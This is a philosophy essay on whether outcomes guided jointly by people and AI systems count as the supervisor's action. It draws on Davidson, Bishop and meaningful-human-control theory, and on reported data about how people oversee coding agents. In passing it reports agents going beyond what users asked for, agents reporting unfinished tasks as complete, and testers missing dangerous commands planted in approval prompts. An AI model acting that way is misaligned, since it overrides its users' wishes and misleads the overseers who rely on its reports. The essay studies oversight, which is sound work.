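# Shared guidance between human supervisors and AI systems: whose action is it?

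## The question and the ideas it needs

In shared guidance, a person and an automated system both help to steer the same behaviour. Drivers share guidance with driver-assistance systems, pilots with autopilots, and military operators with weapons that find their own targets. Often the human is a supervisor, who oversees a running system and may be able to correct or stop it. The philosophy of action asks what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. It developed around cases of people moving their own limbs, and it fits supervisors less well because much of the movement happens without them.

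Suppose a driver has switched on a system that steers her car through town. Her hands are in her lap and her eyes are on the road. A cyclist wobbles out from the kerb, and the car swerves around him. The driver sees the cyclist, sees the car start to move over, thinks this is exactly right, and does nothing. Whose action was the swerve?

The swerve might be the driver's action, since she wanted it and could perhaps have stopped it. It might be the car's, if a machine of this kind can act at all, since the steering system detected the cyclist and turned the wheels. It might belong to both of them, as carrying a sofa belongs to the two people at its ends. Or it might be nobody's action, just a lucky event. Hardly anyone would call the swerve hers if she had been asleep, or deny her a share in it if she had turned the wheel along with the system. The case is harder to judge when she is awake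 and content but idle.

### Actions and their causes

According to the causal theory of action, the most influential general answer, an event is a person's action when that person's own mental states cause it in the right way. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) gives the standard version, which goes back to a 1963 paper, in *Essays on Actions and Events*. He holds that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind (such as a desire or a sense of duty) and a belief that this act is of that kind. Together, these two mental states explain the act by causing it. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on.

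The reason has to cause the action because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A motorist nearing a turn has a reason to raise his arm, since he needs to signal, but he may raise it to wave to a friend instead. Davidson proposes that the reason he acted on is the one that caused the movement. In the swerve case, the driver has an excellent reason to want the car to move over, and it does. On the causal theory, that does not yet settle whether the swerve was her action, because she approved of it when the car was already moving and, as far as the story goes, her approval changed nothing.

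An action need not be intentional in every respect. In a 1971 paper, Davidson proposes that a person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under at least one description. If she tips out a cup of coffee thinking it is tea, spilling the coffee is her action, even though she did not mean to spill coffee. If someone else jiggles her hand and the coffee spills, she does nothing intentionally, so the spilling is not her action.

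In the same paper, Davidson discusses how far an action reaches. A basic action, such as moving a finger, is one a person does without doing it by means of anything else. People do everything else by means of basic actions. A man moves his finger and thereby flicks a switch, lights a room and, without knowing it, warns a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions, each of which includes a further consequence. He borrows Joel Feinberg's term "accordion effect" for the way these descriptions can include more or fewer consequences. Once a queen has poured poison into a king's ear, she has nothing more to do, and only the poison's effect is still to come. Davidson writes, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," though he later added a note that the sentence is misleading out of context.

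In the car case, pressing the button that starts the steering system is clearly the driver's action. If the accordion stretches far enough, then by pressing the button she also steered around a cyclist she would not see for another ten minutes. That seems to attribute too much to her. Unlike poison, which simply runs its course, a steering system keeps correcting the car's path as the road changes, and it is not obvious that "nature" covers this.

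Sitting still could also be her action if she did it on purpose, since Davidson counts intentional omissions as actions and is willing to stretch "bodily movement" to include standing fast. But that action would be letting the swerve go ahead, which may not be the same as swerving.

### The right cause by the wrong route

Causation by suitable mental states is still not enough to make a movement an action, and the best-known counterexample is Davidson's own, from 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to get rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do so by loosening his hold. This thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that they would have justified, but he did not let go on purpose. His grip failed, and it seems wrong to say that he *did* anything.

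Philosophers call such a path a deviant causal chain. An intention causes the intended event, but in a way that stops the event from being the agent's intentional action. The climber as first described has only a desire and a belief, but the problem is the same. Davidson saw that requiring the desire and belief to first produce a wish to let go only moves the problem, since one can ask again how the wish loosened the hand. Starting from an intention doesn't help either. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the climber can form the intention to let go immediately and then lose control of his hands. Davidson despaired of ever spelling out what "the right way" is, and Keil thinks his despair showed insight.

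In a second example, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, the causal chain goes wrong at a different point. A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him, and misses widely. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead and his shot caused the death, but few people would say he killed the victim intentionally.

Keil distinguishes the two cases using terms from the philosopher John Bishop. In *basic deviance*, the fault lies between the mental state and the bodily movement, as with the climber, so the person performs no action. In the other kind, which we can call *later deviance*, the fault lies between the movement and its further effects. The gunman did act, since he intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at the victim, but it is unclear whether he also killed the victim intentionally.

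The two kinds differ in whether the chain goes astray before or after the agent has done his part, not in whether it does so inside or outside his body. Keil reports a case from Stoecker in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a useless substance. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The chain goes astray inside his body, but only after he has done his part, so this case is of the same kind as the one with the pigs.

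Supervised machines mostly raise cases of later deviance. The driver means to press the button and her finger presses it, so anything strange happens after that. Suppose the car's sensors never registered the cyclist, and the car swerved because the software misread a strip of fresh tar as the edge of the lane. Much as in the pigs example, the driver gets the swerve she would have wanted, when she would have wanted it, but for a reason unrelated to the cyclist.

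Basic deviance can still occur when someone is driving, but it then arises in the driver's body. For example, a driver may decide to grab the wheel and be so frightened by the decision that her arm jerks and turns it. Similarly, a driver who means to let the car carry on may be so alarmed by the thought that she freezes, and then her sitting still is not something she does.

Keil argues that deviance cannot just be departure from the agent's plan, because every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, and plans never specify every detail. His objection applies especially strongly to supervisors. Someone who steers by hand has at least a rough idea of the line she means to take around a cyclist, but the driver in the running case had no such idea when she switched the system on, so there was hardly any plan for the swerve to depart from.

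Keil also notes that a chain is not deviant if something unexpected happens along the way but the agent notices, adjusts, and still reaches the goal. So what she can correct seems to matter, as well as what she started.

### Guidance and guidance control

Di Nucci takes that thought further in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. He argues that the climber and the wild pigs unsettle us because both stories depend on a lack of control, and he recommends replacing the causal theory with an idea that Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978. For Frankfurt, a movement is a person's action when it occurs under that person's *guidance*, which means that she is ready and able to correct its course, whether or not she ever has to. Whether a movement is an action therefore depends on the person's relation to it while it is happening.

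*Guidance control* comes from a theory with a different purpose. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, presents it as the control that moral responsibility requires. Roughly, the process that leads to the behaviour must respond to reasons and be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Responsibility and control*, apply their theory to omissions, consequences and emotions as well as actions, so it covers many things that people wouldn't usually call actions.

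Because the two ideas share a word, it is easy to mistakenly infer one from the other. Showing that the driver stood ready to correct the swerve does not show that she is morally responsible for it, nor does her responsibility show that she was guiding the car.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The third phrase in this family, "meaningful human control", began in an argument about weapons. British ministers had told parliament that weapon systems would always stay under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human authority, would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over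 individual attacks".

The adjective was there for a reason. Some human always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, and Article 36 held that this alone was clearly too little. It named three requirements and allowed that there might be more:

- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why a given object has come up as a target.
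- A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

That November, Article 36 took the phrase to Geneva. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked the states attending at what point human control over a weapons system stops being meaningful. The phrase caught on, though people often left out "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, warned that people were using it to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks, and urged them to say which they meant.

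The same ambiguity affects the car. The driver has a fair amount of control over whether the system is running at all. Over this particular swerve she has less, and by the second of Article 36's requirements she would have none that counts, since no positive action of hers started it. (The requirement was for lethal attacks, and it would be a harsh rule for lane changes.)

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that neither policy-makers nor engineers could say exactly what "meaningful human control" meant. They set out to supply a theory of it that would also apply to self-driving cars, and they built it on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza applied that idea mostly to the workings of a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the autonomous system as part of the mechanism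 through which humans decide and act, and they ask about the whole mechanism what Fischer and Ravizza asked about the person.

The two resulting conditions are tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for what it does.

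On this view, meaningful human control requires more than a human's presence, or even a large causal contribution through intentional acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that someone remote in place and time may be in control, and that a system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's. So the car might well be under meaningful human control when it swerves, and the driver might have very little to do with it.

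### Whose action and whose fault

The 2018 account derives from a theory of responsibility, so it is not enough on its own to settle whose action the swerve was. Someone can own an action without being responsible for the outcome, or be responsible for an outcome without owning the action.

A person can be to blame for something that was outside her control when it happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the standard example of a drunk driver to explain tracing. At the moment of the crash he may be too incapacitated to meet the conditions for responsibility, but he is still answerable because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. People also do things for which they deserve no blame. The excuses that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Fischer and Ravizza include coercive threats. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint still performs an action, but the threat excuses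 her.

Davidson also says that when we hold an agent liable for what her action led to, we are pointing out what that action caused, not crediting her with a second action.

Suppose the car swerves, misses the cyclist and knocks down a pedestrian on the other side. If the driver could foresee this and had time to brake, she may be at fault for not braking, whether or not the swerve was her action. But if no other move would have spared the cyclist, she may be blameless even if the swerve was her action.

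Who acted and who is to blame are related questions, because what a person did is usually part of the case for blaming her, but each needs its own evidence. Someone who confuses them may attribute the action to whoever is easiest to blame. They may also conclude that no one acted when there is a responsibility gap, where blame seems fitting but no one can fairly bear it.

### The order of the tests

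For a jointly guided outcome the tests go best in this order:

1. Name the action and the intention. "The swerve" could mean avoiding this cyclist, moving the car to one side, or letting the system carry on, and the driver may have intended one of these without the others.
2. Examine the causal path from that intention to the event, looking for basic deviance and for later deviance.
3. Test for guidance. Was the supervisor ready to correct the movement as it unfolded, and was she able to?
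4. Test for tracking and tracing. Would the system have behaved differently if the relevant human reasons or the facts had been different, and does its conduct lead back to a person with the right understanding?
5. Assign the action to the human, to the machine, to both, or to nobody.

Naming comes first because we can't examine a causal path until we know which intention and which event it is supposed to connect. Guidance comes after the causal path because it may support a claim that the path does not. For example, the driver's approval did not start the swerve, but she may still have been guiding it. Tracking and tracing come fourth because they bring in people outside the car, and because satisfying them bears first on responsibility. If the designers' reasons shaped the swerve and the designers understood what they were building, we have strong grounds for holding them answerable. In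 the fifth step, we ask whether this also gives them, or the driver, any share in the action.

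## Naming the action and finding who intends it

If someone asked the driver what she was doing as her car moved over for the cyclist, she could truthfully say she was getting home. She might also say she was driving through town, perhaps hesitating over the word "driving". She would be less likely to say she was swerving. All three descriptions fit the moment, but the actions may now belong to different agents, so we have to choose a description before asking whose action it was.

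### One event under several descriptions

Davidson holds that whether a person did something does not depend on how we describe it, though whether she did it *intentionally* can. In his example, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras (a wall hanging). Hamlet doesn't know that the man is Polonius, so he does not intentionally kill Polonius. There is only one killing, and it is Hamlet's action under either description.

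In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified the descriptions under which an action is intentional by repeatedly asking the agent "Why?" Her best-known example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, is a man moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water, and asked why again, he says he is poisoning the people in the house, because the water is contaminated. He acts intentionally under each of these descriptions. If he had answered one of the questions by saying he was not aware he was doing that, he would not have been doing it intentionally.

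The driver can readily answer "Why are you driving through town?" by saying that it is the way home. If asked "Why are you swerving?", she would probably reply that she isn't, the car is. Her reply is some evidence that she is not swerving intentionally, but not proof. Davidson thought that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. A man may be trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes, and succeeding, while knowing only that he is trying. The test can also make an unintentional action look intentional. The driver can learn from the question that the car is swerving, so a confident answer may reflect the question more than any intention she had.

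When Davidson's man flicks the switch, lights the room and warns the prowler, these are three descriptions of one event. But the swerve and the trip home are different events, because the swerve takes two seconds and the trip takes forty minutes. The swerve is part of the trip. This makes little difference when people drive by hand, because whoever makes the trip also makes its parts. It matters a great deal when they delegate, because someone can then do the whole without doing every part. A couple who hire a builder can say that they built a house last year, even though they did not lay the bricks.

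The driver's pressing the button does not settle whose action, if anyone's, the swerve was either. Davidson discusses a man who trips on the edge of a rug while walking into his dining room. The man's own intentional movement caused him to trip, so in a sense he tripped himself, and doing so was an unintentional action of his. But his tripping is a separate event, an effect of what he did. Similarly, the driver did something that later resulted in a swerve, and "making the car swerve" may be another description of her pressing the button. But the swerve itself is a separate event, which happened ten minutes later.

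### Intentions about now and intentions about later

The driver does have an intention that bears on the swerve, since she means to get home. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls intentions about what to do right now *proximal* and intentions about what to do later *distal*. "Distal" now also covers more general aims that a person is already pursuing, like getting home.

Much of the theory of distal intentions comes from Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, who thought Davidson had neglected them. Bratman argues that such intentions settle questions and coordinate what people do over time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can't decide between a holiday in Daytona Beach and one in Poughkeepsie. Even if she thinks them equally good, once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, she can stop deliberating and start booking hotels. The intention has to be fairly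 stable, or there would be no point in booking anything. It is also incomplete, and she fills in the details as the date approaches.

A driver who steers by hand fills in her plan step by step. She means to go home, so she decides to take the bridge, so she moves into the left lane. When the steering system is on, the software fills in most of these steps, and her own intentions get no more specific than something like "go home through town".

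The driver still seems to be driving home throughout the trip, at least in a broad sense. As the encyclopedia describes his view, Falvey points out that people can be doing something in this sense while doing nothing towards it at the moment. For example, someone can be writing a letter this afternoon even while she is in the kitchen making a snack. But the car covers another mile while the driver sits there, whereas the letter gets no longer while its writer is in the kitchen. So we can say that the driver was driving home without knowing who drove the car during her break.

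Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, turned the distinction into a scale for vehicles. They combined it with John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. Their scale orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The intention to steer or brake is the most proximal, the plan to get home is more distal, and social norms and values are more distal still. More distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they affect behaviour only through more proximal ones.

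The order of the reasons matters, not the number of minutes between a reason and the behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater. Her command takes effect about 14 minutes later, but her intention is still as proximal as any can be, because it is about that turn. The driver of our car is sitting inches from the wheel, but her only intention, to get home, is distal.

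The scale also includes the reasons of people outside the vehicle. Drivers typically hold the more proximal reasons, while governments hold distal ones that they express through traffic law. Several reasons can explain a single movement. A car may steer right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, have an early night and do well at work the next day.

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions, plans, values and norms are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes *motivating* reasons, which are the mental states a person acts on, from *normative* reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Both kinds can occur anywhere on the scale from proximal to distal. He concludes that a system under meaningful human control should respond to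 normative reasons, because people's plans can conflict with what they have reason to do.

This is a serious objection to using the scale as a guide for designers. It matters less when we want to know whose action something was, because then we need to know what people actually intended, even if their intentions were foolish. Alida, for example, took the umbrella intentionally even though the sky was clear.

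### Does a plan to get home make the swerve hers?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that people often have a distal reason with no explicit proximal one. For example, a passenger taking a taxi home plans to arrive by a certain time but leaves the turns to the driver. The question is whether any of those turns can count as the passenger's action.

One answer, which we can call the plan view, is that she can if the turn fits her plan closely enough. This view builds on Mele and Paul Moser's proposal for dealing with later deviance, which is roughly that a non-basic action is intentional only if it follows the agent's plan. The gunman did not plan a stampede, so he did not intentionally kill his victim. But the driver planned for the car to notice and avoid obstacles, which is what it did when it came across a cyclist.

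It is hard to say exactly how closely the event must fit the person's plan. The fit can't extend to every detail, because no plan covers every detail, but it should include more than the final result, or the gunman's plan would fit the stampede. A reasonable standard is that the event should come about in roughly the way the person was counting on, without crossing any limit she took for granted. The ordinary swerve meets this standard, but the swerve set off by a strip of tar would not, even though it happened to miss the cyclist. A short cut across a playground to save two minutes would also fail, because she never thought she would need to tell the car not to take one.

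Defenders of the plan view can draw on Davidson. Most people cannot describe how their fingers move when they tie their shoelaces, yet they make those movements intentionally. According to Davidson, they know the movements under a trivial description, as moving their bodies in just the way required to tie the laces. The driver could likewise intend "whatever movements of the car are required to get me home safely", and that description would cover the swerve.

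The two cases differ, though, in that the trivial description picks out movements the person is already making with his own fingers. It does not make anyone else's movements his. If a man with a bad back asks a friend to tie his laces, he also wants whatever finger movements are required, but the friend is still the one who ties the laces.

Perhaps that is only because the friend, like the taxi driver, has intentions of his own, which a steering system may lack. But the plan view also gives odd results when nobody else is involved. A woman in a lift presses the button for the fifth floor, and the lift slows down as it gets there. The slowing fits her plan, and it happened because she pressed the button. She went up to the fifth floor, but it would be strange to say that she braked the lift.

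In one of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's stories about future cars, Lucy is driving home in thick fog, with the autopilot off, when her car cuts the engine and swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. They count the car as responding to her because swerving furthers her more general plan to get home safely. That may well be a good kind of control to have, but the swerve is hardly something Lucy *did*, since she was steering straight ahead.

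John reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on. He doesn't want to stop, so he grabs the wheel and pushes the accelerator. The car disables both and pulls over, because its designers put the legal duty to rescue above the driver's plans. This stop fits neither John's proximal intention nor his plan to go home. Getting out to help is then his own action, even if the stop left him little choice.

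The other answer, which we can call the movement view, is that an action needs an intention about the movement itself. It resembles another of Mele's proposals, that someone does a thing intentionally only if forming the intention to do that very thing directly causes her to do it. The driver formed no intention to swerve before the car swerved, so on the movement view the swerve was not her intentional action.

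Taken strictly, this requirement is too demanding. Even the operator of the Mars vehicle wouldn't meet it, since a radio signal and some motors come between her intention and the turn. It also seems to exclude much of ordinary driving. As Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe, drivers don't usually plan how to brake or accelerate at each bend, and nobody doubts that those small adjustments are theirs.

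A defender of the movement view can reply that the intention need not be a conscious decision. Some philosophers recognise a third level of *motor* intentions, which are finer-grained than proximal ones and control the details of bodily movement. A person steering by hand has motor intentions for every small correction, while the supervisor with her hands in her lap has none that concern the wheel.

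With that amendment, the movement view seems to me closer to the truth about particular swerves. Fit with a plan is better at ruling out ownership than at establishing it, and Mele and Moser's condition was meant only to rule it out. The driver's distal intention is enough to make the trip hers, and to make it true that she had the car take her through town. If the swerve is also hers, something besides the plan must make it so, such as her readiness to correct it.

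### An AI agent that works for hours

The gap between a general intention and the particular steps is widest with AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as email and calendars. The driver at least sees the car swerve, but someone who gives an agent a general instruction in the morning may never learn of most of what it does that day.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a "secretary agent" that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group, called the "principal" because she delegates the work. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour.

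To review each step properly before the agent takes it, she would have to read each message and decide what to do about it, which is the work she wanted to hand over. Baum and colleagues think occasional summaries would be too coarse to capture what she cares about, and some harms become visible only after they have happened. People also monitor poorly over long periods, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues would therefore have her concentrate much of her effort before and after the agent's work, and intervene during it only in cases she has marked out in advance.

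A manager with a human secretary relies on a good deal that nobody writes down. The secretary picks up what matters from working in the office, and the manager can ask whether he sees why something is important. Baum and colleagues argue that neither channel is reliable with an AI agent, so the principal has to make her distal reasons explicit. They call the resulting document a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, which for the secretary agent might look like this:

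- The purposes of the delegation, such as answering correspondence promptly and protecting time for research, with priorities for when these conflict.
- Authorisation boundaries, which fix what the agent may and may not do. It might be free to decline invitations from strangers but not to send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- Considerations, meaning the values, role commitments and institutional norms that should guide the agent where the rules leave a case open. Her commitment to mentoring students belongs here.
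- Escalation triggers, the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her, for instance when it is uncertain or the stakes are high.

Nobody could write a complete agenda, and Baum and colleagues don't ask for one. Much of the content comes from the principal's roles. A supervisor, for example, has duties to her students whether or not she lists them. Baum and colleagues propose a cycle of three phases. In the specification phase, the principal writes the agenda, perhaps testing a draft on simulated cases. In the runtime phase, the agent works under it. In the inspection phase, she examines what the agent did over many steps, looking for commitments she forgot to state and conflicts she left unresolved. People affected by the agent's conduct may also object at this point. She then revises the agenda and the cycle starts again.

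All of this depends on the agent responding to the agenda. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They hold that people should delay high-risk deployments until AI systems can meet the requirements. They also concede that agendas and inspection records could become a ritual that merely looks like control.

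### The week of declined meetings

In their main example of what inspection can reveal, the agent declines several meetings over a week. It has a decent reason each time: the slot is taken, the sender is unfamiliar, or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators. By Friday the agent has turned away a disproportionate number of students. The principal takes mentoring seriously and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't have seen it from any single refusal.

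Whether she intended what happened depends on the description:

| Description | Did the principal intend it? |
|---|---|
| Having an agent handle her correspondence | Yes. She set it up for this. |
| Declining low-priority requests | Yes, as a general policy. |
| Declining a particular student's request for Thursday | Not specifically, since she never heard of it. It fits her policy only if the request really was low-priority. |
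| Cutting back on supervising students | No. It goes against her commitment to mentoring. |

The driver intended the trip as a whole but not the individual swerves. Here the parts fit the plan more easily than the whole does. Each refusal roughly follows the policy, but the week's pattern conflicts with something she cares about more. Steps that each fit a plan may together make something that doesn't, so anyone applying the plan view has to check the pattern as well as the steps.

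She deliberately set up the agent with a certain policy, and the pattern is a consequence of that. This differs from unintentionally spilling coffee that she took for tea, where she intended a movement of her own, tipping out the cup. If she had declined each meeting herself, "cutting back on supervision" would likewise be an unintended description of things she did on purpose, but she didn't decline them herself. Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for the pattern even if she was not at fault, but this concerns her responsibility and leaves open whether turning the students away was her action.

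The cycle can change the verdict for the following week. Suppose she inspects the record on Friday, notices what has happened to the students, and leaves the agenda as it is. She still forms no intention about any particular refusal, but knowingly letting the pattern continue is something she does. If she instead adds a trigger that makes the agent consult her before declining a student, she will form a proximal intention about each of those refusals, and refusing will be her decision.

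A written agenda is useful evidence of what the principal intended, and its triggers determine which steps she will make up her mind about. Having an agenda does not mean she has intentions about the other steps.

### How often people decide on the steps

The best figures on how many steps users really decide on come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

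The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean the user objected to a step. In a sample that Claude classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. It is also hard to tell from such data what people are attending to when they don't interrupt.

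Users who approve every step may not really be deciding on each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness.

The same announcement describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might also have taken more care on projects of their own.

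The other testers intentionally approved the next step, and that approval was certainly their action. But if they never took in what the command was, they did not intentionally approve something dangerous, just as Hamlet did not intentionally kill Polonius. A click on "approve" shows that the user had an intention about that step, but not that the intention covered the description we care about. The rejected plans suggest that users do form real intentions about plans.

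People might do better by setting rules in advance, as the normative agenda requires. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a simple version of this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

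The people who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved every action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. When it asked, they often said yes. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. The rules were much cruder than a normative agenda, which would also give the agent reasons to weigh, but the result suggests that many people will leave an agenda largely unwritten.

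Those 133 actions also separate the plan view from the movement view. The swerve fitted the driver's plan, though the driver had no intention about the swerve itself, whereas these users approved particular steps outside the task they had set. On the plan view, the steps were not the users' actions because they went beyond the plan. On the movement view, they may have been, if the users understood what they were approving. At the very least, allowing those steps was the users' own action.

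## When the causal path runs through a second agent

The driver's intention to get home leads to the swerve around the cyclist through a steering system. If the system is a mechanism, it may be no more of an obstacle to calling the swerve hers than the steering column is. If it is an agent, then the system did the swerving, and it is hard to see how the swerve could also be her action. Philosophers of action have examined the same difficulty on a smaller scale, in stories where a person means to move her own body and someone else helps make it move.

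### The neurophysiologist and the assistant

Christopher Peacocke, a British philosopher, told the best-known of these stories in 1979. A neurophysiologist can read a patient's intentions from her brain. He sees that she intends to raise her arm, decides to make it happen, and stimulates the nerves to her muscles. Her arm goes up just as she intended. As Jesús Aguilar recounts in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Peacocke denies that she raised it. He thinks people have to originate their own actions, and this movement originated with the neurophysiologist.

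John Bishop's 1989 book *Natural Agency* gives a contrasting case. The patient's nerves no longer connect to her muscles, and an assistant holds together the wires that bridge the gap. In the fuller version in David-Hillel Ruben's review, *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, an artificial nerve has snapped, and a friendly neurophysiologist holds the two ends together until someone can solder them. When the patient raises her arm with this help, hardly anyone doubts that she is the one who raises it.

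The assistant is as much an agent as the neurophysiologist. He holds the wires on purpose, and the arm would stay down if he let go. So in both stories the path from intention to movement runs through a second agent's intentional action. Bishop calls such paths "heteromesial", from the Greek for "other" and "middle", and thinks only some of them are deviant. Buckareff (2025) reports in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Myles Brand held that all of them undermine agency.

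Both stories also satisfy the *sensitivity condition*, which Peacocke and others had proposed to rule out deviant causal chains. It requires the movement to depend on the content of the intention, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The condition correctly excludes Davidson's climber, because his nervousness would have opened his hand in the same way if he had intended to let the rope out slowly. But if the patient had intended to raise her arm only to the shoulder, the neurophysiologist would have read that intention and stopped her arm there. The assistant's wires carry whatever signal the patient sends, so her movements also satisfy the condition.

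Bishop traces the difference between the stories to control. He says that how the patient's body moves is entirely up to the neurophysiologist, even if his policy is to match her intentions. The assistant can prevent a movement by letting go, but he cannot choose which movement she makes. That seems right, but a causal theory must explain the difference in terms of causes alone, and it is hard to do this without relying on the notion of control that the theory was meant to explain.

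### Peacocke's ban

To rule such cases out, Peacocke himself proposed that a causal chain leading to intentional behaviour "should not run through the intentions of another person". The sensitivity condition could then exclude the remaining deviant chains.

Aguilar finds this arbitrary. We can clearly conceive of the cases that Peacocke excludes, and the causal theory doesn't otherwise restrict what the links in a chain consist of, so actions can be links just as wires and nerves can. Someone who wants to treat another person's intention differently should be able to explain how it affects the chain in a way that a wire does not.

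The ban also seems to give the wrong result for the assistant, who holds the wires intentionally. A defender could reply that the patient's signal passes through his hands but not his mind, since he needn't know what she is trying to do. The reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up the simple ban, because the signal's route now matters more than the presence of another person.

Taken literally, the ban applies only to persons, so it would never cover a steering system, however much of the driving the system did. We could extend the ban to all agents, but we would need a reason, and Peacocke's stipulation doesn't provide one.

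### Bishop's feedback condition

Bishop looked for the reason in what happens during the movement. Most intentional movements take time, and people adjust them as they go. When a woman reaches for a glass, her brain receives signals about the position of her arm and corrects the reach. She still receives those signals if an assistant is holding the wires, but if a neurophysiologist is controlling her arm, any signals go to him and he makes the corrections.

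He built this into a definition, which he presented as the "Final Breakthrough" in the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. It is easiest to read in four parts. A person performs a basic intentional action, such as raising her arm, if and only if:

1. She has a basic intention to do it.
2. Her having this intention causes her to produce the behaviour that the action involves.
3. The mechanism that leads from the intention to the behaviour satisfies the sensitivity condition.
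4. If this mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to her "central mental processes if to anyone's".

The last part, the *feedback condition*, applies only if there is feedback and that feedback reaches someone's mind. It therefore doesn't rule out the "ballistic" actions that Aguilar (2020) mentions in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, which happen too fast for the agent to affect them once they have begun. It also allows feedback that reaches nobody's mind. A reflex loop through the spinal cord can steady an arm without informing anyone, and the arm's owner still raises it. On the most literal reading, a case violates the condition only when the signal reaches someone else's mind and not the agent's.

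### Why feedback does not settle it

Suppose the neurophysiologist passes the information about the patient's arm to the patient's brain. Bishop lets the assistant relay signals from brain to arm, so, as Aguilar argues, he can hardly forbid a helper to relay signals from arm to brain. The patient now receives feedback, and her case satisfies the whole definition. But the neurophysiologist still decides how the patient's arm moves, so the case looks as deviant as before.

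Ruben makes the opposite objection. In his variant of the snapped nerve, the helper has to keep adjusting his hold as the patient moves, so he watches her arm and gets feedback along with her, or perhaps instead of her. Ruben thinks that she still acts, just as she would if the solderers had installed a device that made the same adjustments. But he takes Bishop to require that the feedback go to the patient *rather than* to the helper. On that reading, Bishop has to say that she does not act.

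The two objections apply to different readings of the condition. If the patient only has to get the signal, even if others do too, then the relay case meets the condition and Bishop counts too much as action. If nobody else may get the signal, then the case of Ruben's watchful helper fails the condition and Bishop counts too little. Neither reading handles both cases. The cases differ in how the helper uses the information. The neurophysiologist uses it to make the patient's arm do what he has decided on, while Ruben's helper uses it to maintain the connection.

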